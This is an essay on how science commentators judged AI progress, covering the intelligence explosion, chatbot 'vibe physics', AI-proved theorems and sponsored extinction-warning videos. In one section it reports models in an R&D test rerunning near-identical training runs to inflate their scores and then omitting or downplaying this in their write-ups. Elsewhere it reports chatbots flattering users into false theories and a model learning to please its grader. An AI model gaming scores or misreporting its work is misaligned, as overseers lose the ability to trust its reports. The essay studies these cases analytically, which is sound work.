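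If experiments are the bottleneck, Hossenfelder's energy limit matters. Software can improve for a while on existing chips, but a company that needs more experiments will eventually need more data centres, which take years to build. Her article would have been stronger if she had made this argument.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was some experimental evidence on this question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, called SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes, so it also gets more out of limited data. Neither of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each one 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

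Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent once Owen and Bye had allowed for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all. When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

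This counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that automated researchers would use computing power ten times more efficiently, since these two models used some of theirs on random noise. It also offers little reassurance to anyone worried about misalignment, because the transcripts show that both models recognised the repeats would falsely inflate their scores.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still couldn't match it. That suggests they have trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

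Tests like these can go out of date within months. In November, the evaluation group METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved even in those.

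Yet on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim this process was running on its own. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power the company uses to develop the next Gemini models.

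These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking partly about how quickly the company releases models, and it released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. A company can release models faster without AI's underlying abilities growing faster. The 70/30 calculation also shows how AI could do most of the coding while people and experiments still delayed everything else. But the October report is better evidence about acceleration because it addressed that question directly, whereas an executive in an interview has products to promote.

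Hossenfelder is right that there has been no intelligence explosion so far. She was also right that AI would begin to improve its own algorithms, and its contribution is growing. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind lists its warning thresholds for the automation and acceleration of AI research as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 per cent.

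### Whether slower means safer

Hossenfelder disputed only how fast AI would improve. A viewer could still easily come away reassured about catastrophe, because people often describe the intelligence explosion and the AI takeover as one event. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold improvement in algorithms would take a year in an explosion. If algorithms kept improving at their ordinary rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the same gain would take ten years, and the resulting system would be equally capable.

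Those extra nine years could be very valuable. Developers could study each generation of models before building the next, and use systems they already understood well to monitor newer ones. Governments could pass laws and replace the ones that didn't work. People could learn from an accident with a moderately capable system before anyone built a dangerous one. In a fast explosion, much of this would have to happen within months, if it happened at all.

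The extra time is enough only if people can make such systems safe before it runs out. Hossenfelder's points about power plants and turbines help to estimate how much time is available, but not how much is needed. If solving misalignment takes 15 years, an AI that arrives in 10 is still too early, even without an intelligence explosion. People may also waste the time, and they are more likely to do so if they think slow progress has already made them safe.

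Slower progress doesn't improve an AI's aims either. The o3 snapshots learned to please their grader during ordinary training, when AI was not rapidly improving itself. A slow increase in capability might even make people less careful about handing over control, since no single step would look dangerous. For example, a company might give its agents a small share of its computing power, see no harm, and give them more the next year.

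Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro lists several ways in which automated AI research could cause harm, including AI progress too fast for human oversight and governance, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind notes that most of the threats involve people with considerable resources.

### Who controls the machine

Hossenfelder agreed with most of what Aschenbrenner wrote about security, and thought that nearly everyone, including every government, was underestimating how much power a superintelligence would give to whoever had it. She accepted that aligning an intelligence far above our own was a serious problem, but argued that people using AI to try to rule the world were a more urgent problem than AI trying to do so itself. She predicted that governments would take control of AGI once they understood this, and joked that asking an AI how to overthrow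 the United States government would then require a security clearance. She stressed that this was a prediction and that she didn't want it to happen.

Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, took a similar position. In the comments under his post on the essay *Situational Awareness*, he thought it plausible that AI that helps bad people destroy the world would become realistic decades before AI that decides to do it by itself.

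One of his readers made two objections. The first was that an AI powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage over all others would also be beyond that country's control, unless somebody had solved alignment first. This may be true of the most powerful systems, but the reader conceded that less powerful AI could do a lot of harm and still follow orders. That may be enough to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to obey, and AI that could replace enough of them would remove that protection against tyranny.

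The second objection was that the order hardly matters if AI is going to kill everyone a few decades later anyway. This assumes that nobody would use those decades well. But it exposes a weakness in Hossenfelder's ranking, because the problem that arrives first isn't always the one to start on first. If misuse becomes dangerous in five years and takes two to prevent, while misalignment becomes dangerous in fifteen and takes twenty to solve, work on misalignment needed to start five years ago.

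Her view of how fast AI can improve also affects her view of misuse. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion in software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company, while one that also involved making chips would spread it across many countries and industries. If Hossenfelder is right that progress depends on the whole physical economy, a single group would find it harder to get far enough ahead to rule everyone else. But more groups would have powerful AI, and any of them could misuse it on a smaller scale.

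Reliable control over an AI's aims would prevent it from pursuing its own, but it could also produce an AI that does whatever its owner wants, including helping with a coup. Preventing both dangers would require an AI that refuses some of its owner's orders and still lets people correct it when it is wrong.

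## 2025 and after: whether chatbots can do physics

Few of these commentators have worked on AI, but most can tell good physics from bad. That skill became useful in 2025, because people with no training in physics began to announce that chatbots had led them to discoveries. Physicists explained why the supposed discoveries were nonsense, and some then concluded that chatbots couldn't do science at all.

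Sceptics made three claims in this period, all too vague to check as stated. The first, that chatbots flatter people into false discoveries, is true if chatbots often endorse theories that an expert would quickly reject. The second, that chatbots cannot produce new science, is false if one of them produces a result that is new, correct and worth having. The third, that their progress has stalled, is false if later models can do work that earlier ones could not.

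### Vibe physics

On 11 July 2025 Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, described on the podcast All-In how he talked to ChatGPT and to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Gizmodo, he would follow a line of questions to "the edge of what's known in quantum physics" and then do "vibe physics". He believed he was close to a discovery.

Kalanick took the name from vibe coding, in which someone tells a chatbot what a program should do and lets it write the code. A vibe coder runs the program and soon finds out whether it works, but Kalanick had nothing to run. Landymore, in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He's Losing It*, made fun of him as a "mere college dropout", but his lack of a degree matters less than his having no way to test his ideas.

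That year, Angela Collier took up the phrase in a video about laypeople, some of them billionaires, who believe a chatbot has led them to new physics. She had already made a video about billionaires who want everyone to know they could have done physics. One viewer, Ken (2025), replied in *Billionaires Could be a Rare Breed of Physicist* that billionaires are physicists, "just with more guts, and a more dangerous laboratory". Chatbots were always available to people with this kind of confidence and seldom disagreed with them.

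The astrophysicist and science writer Ethan Siegel called vibe physics "the ultimate example of AI slop". A forum thread, *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, quotes his complaint that chatbots lie to people about how plausible their ideas are. He added that the models can't even uncover known basic physics. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that a network predicted orbits well without learning the law of gravity.

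In *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025), a post on his blog 4gravitons, the physicist Matthew von Hippel wrote that amateurs think they supply the intuition while the AI checks it, and that they have this backwards. He described the AI as "great at vibes" and "awful at checking things". It could do the mathematics only if someone could phrase the problem as a short program or an olympiad question. For anything else it had to rely on other software, which the amateur could have used directly.

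There is good evidence that chatbots of that time flattered people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily, and partly blamed training on their thumbs-up ratings. The next month Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, spent about 300 hours discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT that they had developed together. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* found that he had asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and that ChatGPT had reassured him every time. He lost faith in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly wrong. Gemini may have answered differently only because it was starting a new conversation, while ChatGPT was continuing one that already contained weeks of its own praise.

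Ivo Petrov and colleagues measured this tendency in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered theorems from recent mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false theorem as true 29 per cent of the time. Kalanick's hosts had seemed happy to agree with him, but Gizmodo reported that they later joked about "AI psychosis".

### More papers

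In her July 2025 interview with Hunter, Hossenfelder worried more about the professionals. She said journals already publish too many theory papers that lead nowhere, and AI would add so many recycled ideas that the original ones would be lost. She described writing such papers as "already pretty much an automated process" in which physicists invent a particle that nobody needs, adjust the parameters until it more or less works, put it in the standard format and submit it.

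If she is right, a chatbot's success in writing a publishable physics paper partly reflects the journals' low standards. She hoped the flood of such papers would make their pointlessness so obvious that physicists would finally do something about it, though they would first have to get through a "valley of despair".

The flood of papers she forecast seems to have started. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* ("Mathematics has fallen to AI; how long can physics hold out?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that physicists posted about 30 per cent more papers in high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. Colleagues became warier of the papers as they became easier to read, which makes sense because good prose used to be a sign of careful work. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers are nonsense, so it confirms only the part of her forecast about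 quantity.

### Claims that progress had stalled

In November 2024, Hossenfelder released a video titled "AI Scaling Hits Wall, Rumours Say. How Serious is it?" Scaling means improving models by giving them more data and computing power. According to The Sociable's *The coming AI winter* (2024), her message was that language models may be nearing a plateau. She cited Bill Gates, who had predicted that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had said similar things for years.

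Marcus made the case himself in Fortune in February 2025. He relied partly on remarks by people in the industry, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and the computer scientist Cal Newport found it slightly better than its predecessors for some purposes and worse for others. His essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* captures the mood of that month well.

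*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect a stall. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as its computing power, data and size grow, and the errors fall very slowly. If they fall in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is computing power, halving them takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much computing, and halving them again takes about a million times as much as at the start. The paper concluded that no reasonable effort would make language models reliable enough for science.

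The argument assumes that a result can be only as reliable as the model that produces it, but checking can make the result more reliable. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of completing a 1,000-step argument without a mistake. If a program can recognise each wrong step and send it back, the same model will complete all 1,000 steps correctly in about 1,010 attempts, even though its error rate is unchanged.

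Developers exploited this in mathematics, where programs can check the steps. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the dates of the results that followed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, settled a fairly well-known open problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It released 706 significant results on one day in October, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled on 20 November.

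The claim that AI had stalled was therefore wrong. A narrower claim, that adding data and computing power alone was bringing smaller gains, had some merit, and Marcus did write of "pure scaling". But viewers who heard that AI had hit a wall would hardly have expected the progress it made in 2026.

Like the physicists, experts in mathematics and forecasting underestimated AI. Shortly before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who follows AI closely, speculated that AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

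### Fifty unpublished problems

In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, but it did better than he expected. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems, small but real findings that would take someone at the top of the field about a day. They collected fifty. Because none of the answers had appeared online, a model couldn't have memorised them.

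By September leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems in a preliminary set. When the full set of 50 was ready, GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the official ones on nearly 90 per cent of the problems. The physicists showed Astra the official answers to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, and Astra replied that the mistakes were in the official answers. It was right in all but one case, which was something of a trick question. Astra had therefore solved 49 of the 50, with one prompt per problem and for less than $3 per correct answer, and roughly five of the official answers must have been wrong. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of them, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to remark on in nearly every paper.

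This is much better evidence than the stories physicists tell on social media. In one such story, Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken its author a year and 500 pages of calculation. That is impressive, but the thesis may well have been in the model's training data.

Raju's test is also a fair reply to von Hippel's complaint in August 2025 that models were awful at checking, because it showed that a model can now find subtle errors in specialists' work.

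Hossenfelder seems to have changed her mind before most of these results. In a 2019 blog post quoted by Mind Matters, she called the algorithms of the day "elaborate ways of fitting and extrapolating data" that do not propose models. In July 2025 she said language models were "not truly creative". Probably around the beginning of 2026, she made a video about which the only available account is a machine-generated one, Summify's *AI is changing the World Of Theoretical Physics, Fast*. It refers to her as "he", so its details are unreliable. According to this account, she said that AI could now solve nontrivial problems in theoretical physics, and that theorists might end up interpreting results that machines had produced. She still expected a flood of mediocre papers, partly because a ChatGPT subscription costs far less than a junior researcher.

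There is no sign that Collier has revised her views, and her complaint about vibe physics gave her little reason to. Kalanick lacked two things that Raju's contributors had, knowledge of what a good problem looks like and answers to compare with, and a better chatbot wouldn't have given him either.

### What a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and the hypothesis, if true, puts a tight limit on the estimate's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero.

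Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He published it as a four-page note and a mass of computer code, without a paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The code is in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check that each step follows from earlier ones. Independent mathematicians ran several such programs on it and announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

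The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving on to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A crucial suggestion in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new mathematics, though anyone who still holds that AI can't discover things might point out that Alpöge did a lot of the work. Gizmodo's version of the claim, from the summer of Kalanick's interview, is that chatbots can't make new scientific discoveries "on their own". It is also not quite certain that the problem was beyond people working alone, because mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria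 Masullo wrote without AI.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, announced in late October, is a better test of the claim as Gizmodo put it, because the experts who reviewed the proof say a language model produced it. It is also closer to physics. The theory, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954, describes forces whose carriers, such as the gluons that hold quarks together, are themselves subject to the force. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese account of the result, says Yang and Mills knew of a serious flaw in their equations, which seemed to require charged particles without mass. Nobody had ever seen such particles. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and kept them to himself for that reason, but Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful.

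Physicists have since used the quantum version of the theory with great success, although nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense. OpenAI's model proved this in four-dimensional spacetime for the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no quarks. The proof settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, a modern form of Pauli's worry, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and this was still open in late November.

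A committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official description of the prize problem. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but the committee had to check whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. In an update on 3 November, it reported that it was comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on.

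According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the group's brief also covers the full theory of quarks and gluons and theories that would complete the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles and forces. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November with a list of the problems it already knew about. It marked the material as unassessed, so those results should not be counted yet.

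Hossenfelder's phrase "not truly creative" is harder to test than a theorem, because one could say that a model merely combines ideas people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he was stunned to find his favourite trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant part of mathematics. But Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again, so if recombining old ideas isn't creative, most human mathematics isn't creative either.

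In the 2025 interview, Hossenfelder described a similar job for AI. She had worked on the idea that dark matter behaves like a superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction, and found that many useful connections between dark matter and superfluids were missed because so few people knew both subjects. She thought AI might help to make those connections. That view fits the evidence from mathematics better than her remark about creativity does.

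### What is left for physicists

According to Huxiu, AI has not yet made a discovery that physicists recognise as major, and it is perhaps six to twelve months further behind in physics than in mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof doesn't change this much, because physicists had assumed its conclusion for decades. So the claim that chatbots can't produce new science is false for theorems and calculations, but nobody has refuted it for discoveries about nature.

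Part of the reason is that physics has nothing like Lean for its deepest questions. Physicists can check a calculation, but they need an experiment to find out whether the theory behind it describes the world. One researcher told Huxiu's readers about a new approach to quantum gravity, developed with GPT-6 Astra, that no experiment or machine can test. The researcher is presumably far better informed than Kalanick, but both have a theory they find promising and no way to find out whether it is true.

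Kenneth Chang drew a similar contrast with mathematics in *The New York Times*. The Russian site InoSMI published a translation of Chang's article (2026) under a headline meaning that AI is powerless in this field and only people can work in it. Few of the physicists who use AI would agree. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, thanks Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Karch, who gets his subscription free from OpenAI, runs AI agents almost around the clock. A postdoctoral researcher told APS News (2026) that a chatbot cut coding tasks from four or five hours to 10 or 15 minutes.

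Other physicists are more troubled. In March 2026 Matthew Schwartz of Harvard spoke to young researchers who had come for career advice. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reproduces his slide: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." Raju slept badly for a couple of nights after seeing his results, and he has stopped taking on doctoral students for now. Students have always developed their intuition by doing long calculations, and it isn't clear how they will develop it if they no longer need to do them. Sarah Demers of Yale, who is leading work on an AI policy for the American Physical Society, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that what endures about the practice of physics "does not change with AI".

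AI also does worse on more open-ended tasks. In the two case studies from AI as Normal Technology, agents completed the engineering for unpublished AI papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

Raju's problems were easier in this respect, because an expert had already judged each one worth solving and stated it clearly enough to have a definite answer. The particle physicist and podcaster Daniel Whiteson apparently pointed to the same gap in April. The summary of *Will AI solve physics?* (2026), an episode of Daniel and Kelly's Extraordinary Universe, lists finding original problems among AI's weaknesses.

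### From theorems to danger

These results are most relevant to the first step in Soares's argument, that AI will become more capable than people at nearly all mental work. A commentator can no longer dismiss that step by saying that chatbots only rearrange what people have written. None of the results involved an AI harming anyone, and whether they make a catastrophe more likely is a separate question.

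Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, drew a much stronger conclusion. He called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and, as Williams reports, compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. A bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, but the early stages of enrichment are the most laborious, so nearly nine-tenths of the work is done by 15 per cent.

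The comparison assumes that intelligence, like enrichment, is a single quantity that rises towards a dangerous level. Williams suggests instead that the ability to prove theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models struggle to plan a wedding. The rejected AI research supports this a little, because if intelligence were a single quantity, it would be odd for AI to settle Millennium problems while experts were rejecting its attempts at ordinary research questions. Models are improving so quickly, though, that this support may not last.

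AI will probably improve next at tasks whose results a machine can check. Hacking is such a task, like proving theorems, because each attempt either works or fails and a model can try thousands of times. An AI could not practise taking over a country this way. It would have to judge unfamiliar people and situations over months, with no program to reject its mistakes. Progress in mathematics is therefore a reason to worry about hacking, but only weak evidence that an AI could take over a country.

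Vibe physics is less reassuring than it looks, though. Sceptics cite it as evidence that chatbots are incompetent, and in 2025 chatbots were incompetent at physics. But over three weeks ChatGPT persuaded Brooks of a worthless theory, and there is no sign that anyone intended it to. An AI trying to get people's cooperation could be wrong about quantum mechanics as long as it convinced people who can't check what it tells them.

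A proof also contains no information about the aims of the system that found it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. Claude needed only a mathematician and some computers, but Bostrom was describing a far more powerful system with an open-ended goal. Because Claude could solve the problem without more resources, its success is no evidence of what it would do if it needed them.

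The results are more informative about whether people can keep checking what AI does. No person has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Mathematicians trust it because the statement is short and familiar and several programs have verified the rest. For Yang–Mills, the statement itself needed checking. Five leading experts spent several weeks on it and found that the initial version fell short of what OpenAI had announced. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone. But most of what companies ask AI agents to do is harder to state exactly than a theorem, and few companies have an expert like David Gross to check the wording.

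Raju's fifty problems raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. The physicists discovered their errors because they asked Astra to explain its answers and took the explanation seriously. If developers had used the official answers to train Astra, they would have rewarded it for repeating the experts' mistakes.

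## 2025 to 2026: science channels divide over extinction warnings, and sponsors pay for some of them

While Collier was making fun of vibe physics, several other science channels, some much larger than Hossenfelder's, were telling viewers that AI might escape human control and even kill everyone. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for some of these videos and helped write at least one. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that top experts think AI poses an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war. That is a little stronger than the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but didn't estimate its size.

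ControlAI turned to popular channels because hardly anyone watched its own. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that all the videos on ControlAI's channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. It reports 1.6 million views for one paid collaboration in 2025 and 1.8 million for an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored.

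ControlAI, which had fewer than 15 staff, says it made 14 videos with creators in 2025. Their channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total, though people who follow several of them are counted more than once. The group also counts more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. Its *2025 Impact report* takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

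### What the channels told viewers

Hank Green, who studied biochemistry and is one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, hosted SciShow's "We've Lost Control of AI" in late October 2025. The episode compared AI with the Manhattan Project, and Green read out the 2023 statement. According to *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a hostile essay on fromjason.xyz, he read it almost word for word but left out "extinction".

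The essayist wondered whether Green wanted to spare his viewers or was embarrassed. Green's later statement to The Washington Post suggests another explanation. He wrote that he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", but that he was a very optimistic person and the technology was very weird. Someone with that view might be willing to warn about a loss of control but not about extinction. Green may therefore have limited SciShow's warning to what he believed, though this is only a guess.

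According to a third-party summary, *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, Green's main worry seems to be that a few companies, through recommendation systems and chatbots, now influence how billions of people understand the world. Scientific American reported that in August 2026 he apologised to his fans after realising how heavily he had come to rely on AI in preparing his videos.

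Rational Animations, an animation channel, went much further than SciShow. Its *RA x ControlAI video* describes a film that starts with today's chatbots and ends with AI that is far smarter than all of humanity, has "God-like capabilities" and poses a significant risk of extinction. Carroll had called this kind of argument nonsense two years earlier. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, and Miotti adapted the script from *The Compendium*, an online book about extinction risk that Miotti had co-written. ControlAI gave extensive feedback on the drafts.

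MinuteEarth, a channel with 3.2 million subscribers, published a video called *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*. In its description, Goldenberg asks what specifically a misaligned AI could do if it decided to kill us, which many warnings leave vague. His references include a sceptic, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Vermeer examined whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate. He concluded that it would be immensely difficult, but he couldn't rule it out. The AI would also have to survive without people, who at present run the power stations and make the chips. This obstacle fits Hossenfelder's argument that robots will take decades.

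Dave Farina, who made his name on the channel Professor Dave Explains by debunking flat-earthers and other science deniers, was the most open about his uncertainty. He released a video called "Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity?" in the summer of 2025, and the next year he interviewed Miotti in *Superintelligent AI*. Farina told viewers that this subject was unlike his usual ones because flat-earthers are wrong, whereas both sides in the argument about AI are predicting an uncertain future. He said he didn't really know his own position, but by the end he was "definitely convinced of a credible extinction risk" and thought its probability was higher than single digits.

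Farina was also wrong to think the experts had reached something like a consensus. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, but many put the risk much lower or much higher. Still, 5 per cent is high enough to justify Farina's more modest conclusion that people should take the possibility seriously.

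Carl Brown, who has worked in software since the 1980s and runs the channel Internet of Bugs, criticises SciShow, Kyle Hill and Kurzgesagt in a video called *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. The title of Kurzgesagt's video, "A.I. - Humanity's Final Invention?", echoes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, because it could design better machines itself. Brown also lists a video titled "Superintelligent A.I. Will Be Unstoppable", apparently Hill's.

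The channels' links with ControlAI vary a good deal.

| Channel | Video | Link with ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| SciShow | We've Lost Control of AI | Paid sponsor |
| Rational Animations | What if AI just keeps getting smarter? | Partner; Miotti helped to write the script |
| MinuteEarth | Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All | Description sends viewers to its campaign, with no mention of payment |
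| Professor Dave Explains | Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity?, then the interview | Farina sends viewers to its campaign, with no mention of payment |
| Hank Green's own channel | Interview with Nate Soares | None; unsponsored |
| Kyle Hill and Kurzgesagt | The videos Brown criticises | None established |

Brown calls ControlAI the sponsor of "some of these videos", but his description identifies only SciShow's. Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI risk, has given Kurzgesagt grants for other videos. Those grants are a reason to look more closely at what Kurzgesagt says about AI, but they don't show that anyone paid for this video.

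### The charge of propaganda

Brown thinks these channels are acting as the AI industry's public relations arm. He argues that AI companies would rather have people worry about a science-fiction apocalypse than about disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. The fromjason.xyz essay takes the same view, and adds that SciShow's whole episode was an advertisement, unlike an ordinary sponsored video, in which an advertisement interrupts a programme the channel would have made anyway.

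Some of their complaints about the episode are valid. Green illustrated a point about alignment with a test of whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone make biological weapons, and Brown pointed out that Anthropic had disabled the model's safeguards for the test. Testers do this to find out how dangerous a model would be if somebody got around the safeguards. The result is useful, but it isn't evidence that Claude was pursuing its own aims.

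Brown's complaint about the Manhattan Project is weaker. The dates in his sources suggest that he was comparing how quickly the two technologies developed. Niels Bohr announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the United States bombed Hiroshima six and a half years later, while researchers have been working on neural networks since the 1940s. AI has developed much more slowly than the bomb, but its past pace is a poor guide to its current one, because for decades computers were too weak to run large networks. Brown also objected to the episode's use of OpenAI's claim to have reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers had indeed rebuked OpenAI, but the proofs of 2026 are enough to show that AI is good at mathematics.

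Both critics accused Green of misdescribing the 2023 statement. Green had correctly told viewers that its signatories included Nobel Prize winners. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who won a share of the chemistry prize in 2024. The essay's author replied that the Nobel laureates had signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Brown partly corrects this in a list of sources, noting that Hinton signed both documents but overlooking Hassabis.

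The critics are right that many more laureates signed the Red Lines document, including the physicists John Hopfield and Giorgio Parisi, and that it never mentions extinction. The risks it lists include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. But it also warns that AI may soon far surpass human capabilities and that meaningful human control will become increasingly hard to keep. Permanently losing that control would be an AI catastrophe even if everyone survived. SciShow could have cited the Red Lines document and given much the same warning.

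Brown also accuses the channels of spreading the idea that nobody can stop AI. This seems unfair to ControlAI, whose campaign assumes that governments can. Miotti told Farina that inevitability is "a very, very convenient narrative" for the companies, because people who believe it won't try to stop them. He and Brown agree about this. The confusion may come from titles like "Superintelligent A.I. Will Be Unstoppable". A superintelligence might be unstoppable once built, but that doesn't make building one inevitable.

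It is harder to say whether the warnings help the industry. The usual theory is regulatory capture, in which large companies support strict rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The essay claims that ControlAI has opaque funding and wants AI licences that would end open-source models. Licences that only a few companies could obtain would suit those companies, but a ban on superintelligence would suit them much less, because their investors are paying for the chance that they will build it.

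Miotti made this argument to Farina, and added that if Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would dismiss it as hype for the next iPhone. The comparison is catchy but weak, because a bomb wouldn't help Apple sell phones, whereas a reputation for building the most powerful technology in history does help an AI company raise money. Miotti made a better argument when he said that some chief executives were more vocal about the risks years ago and have backed away from them as pressure from investors grew. If warnings of extinction attracted investors, one would expect those executives to have become more vocal.

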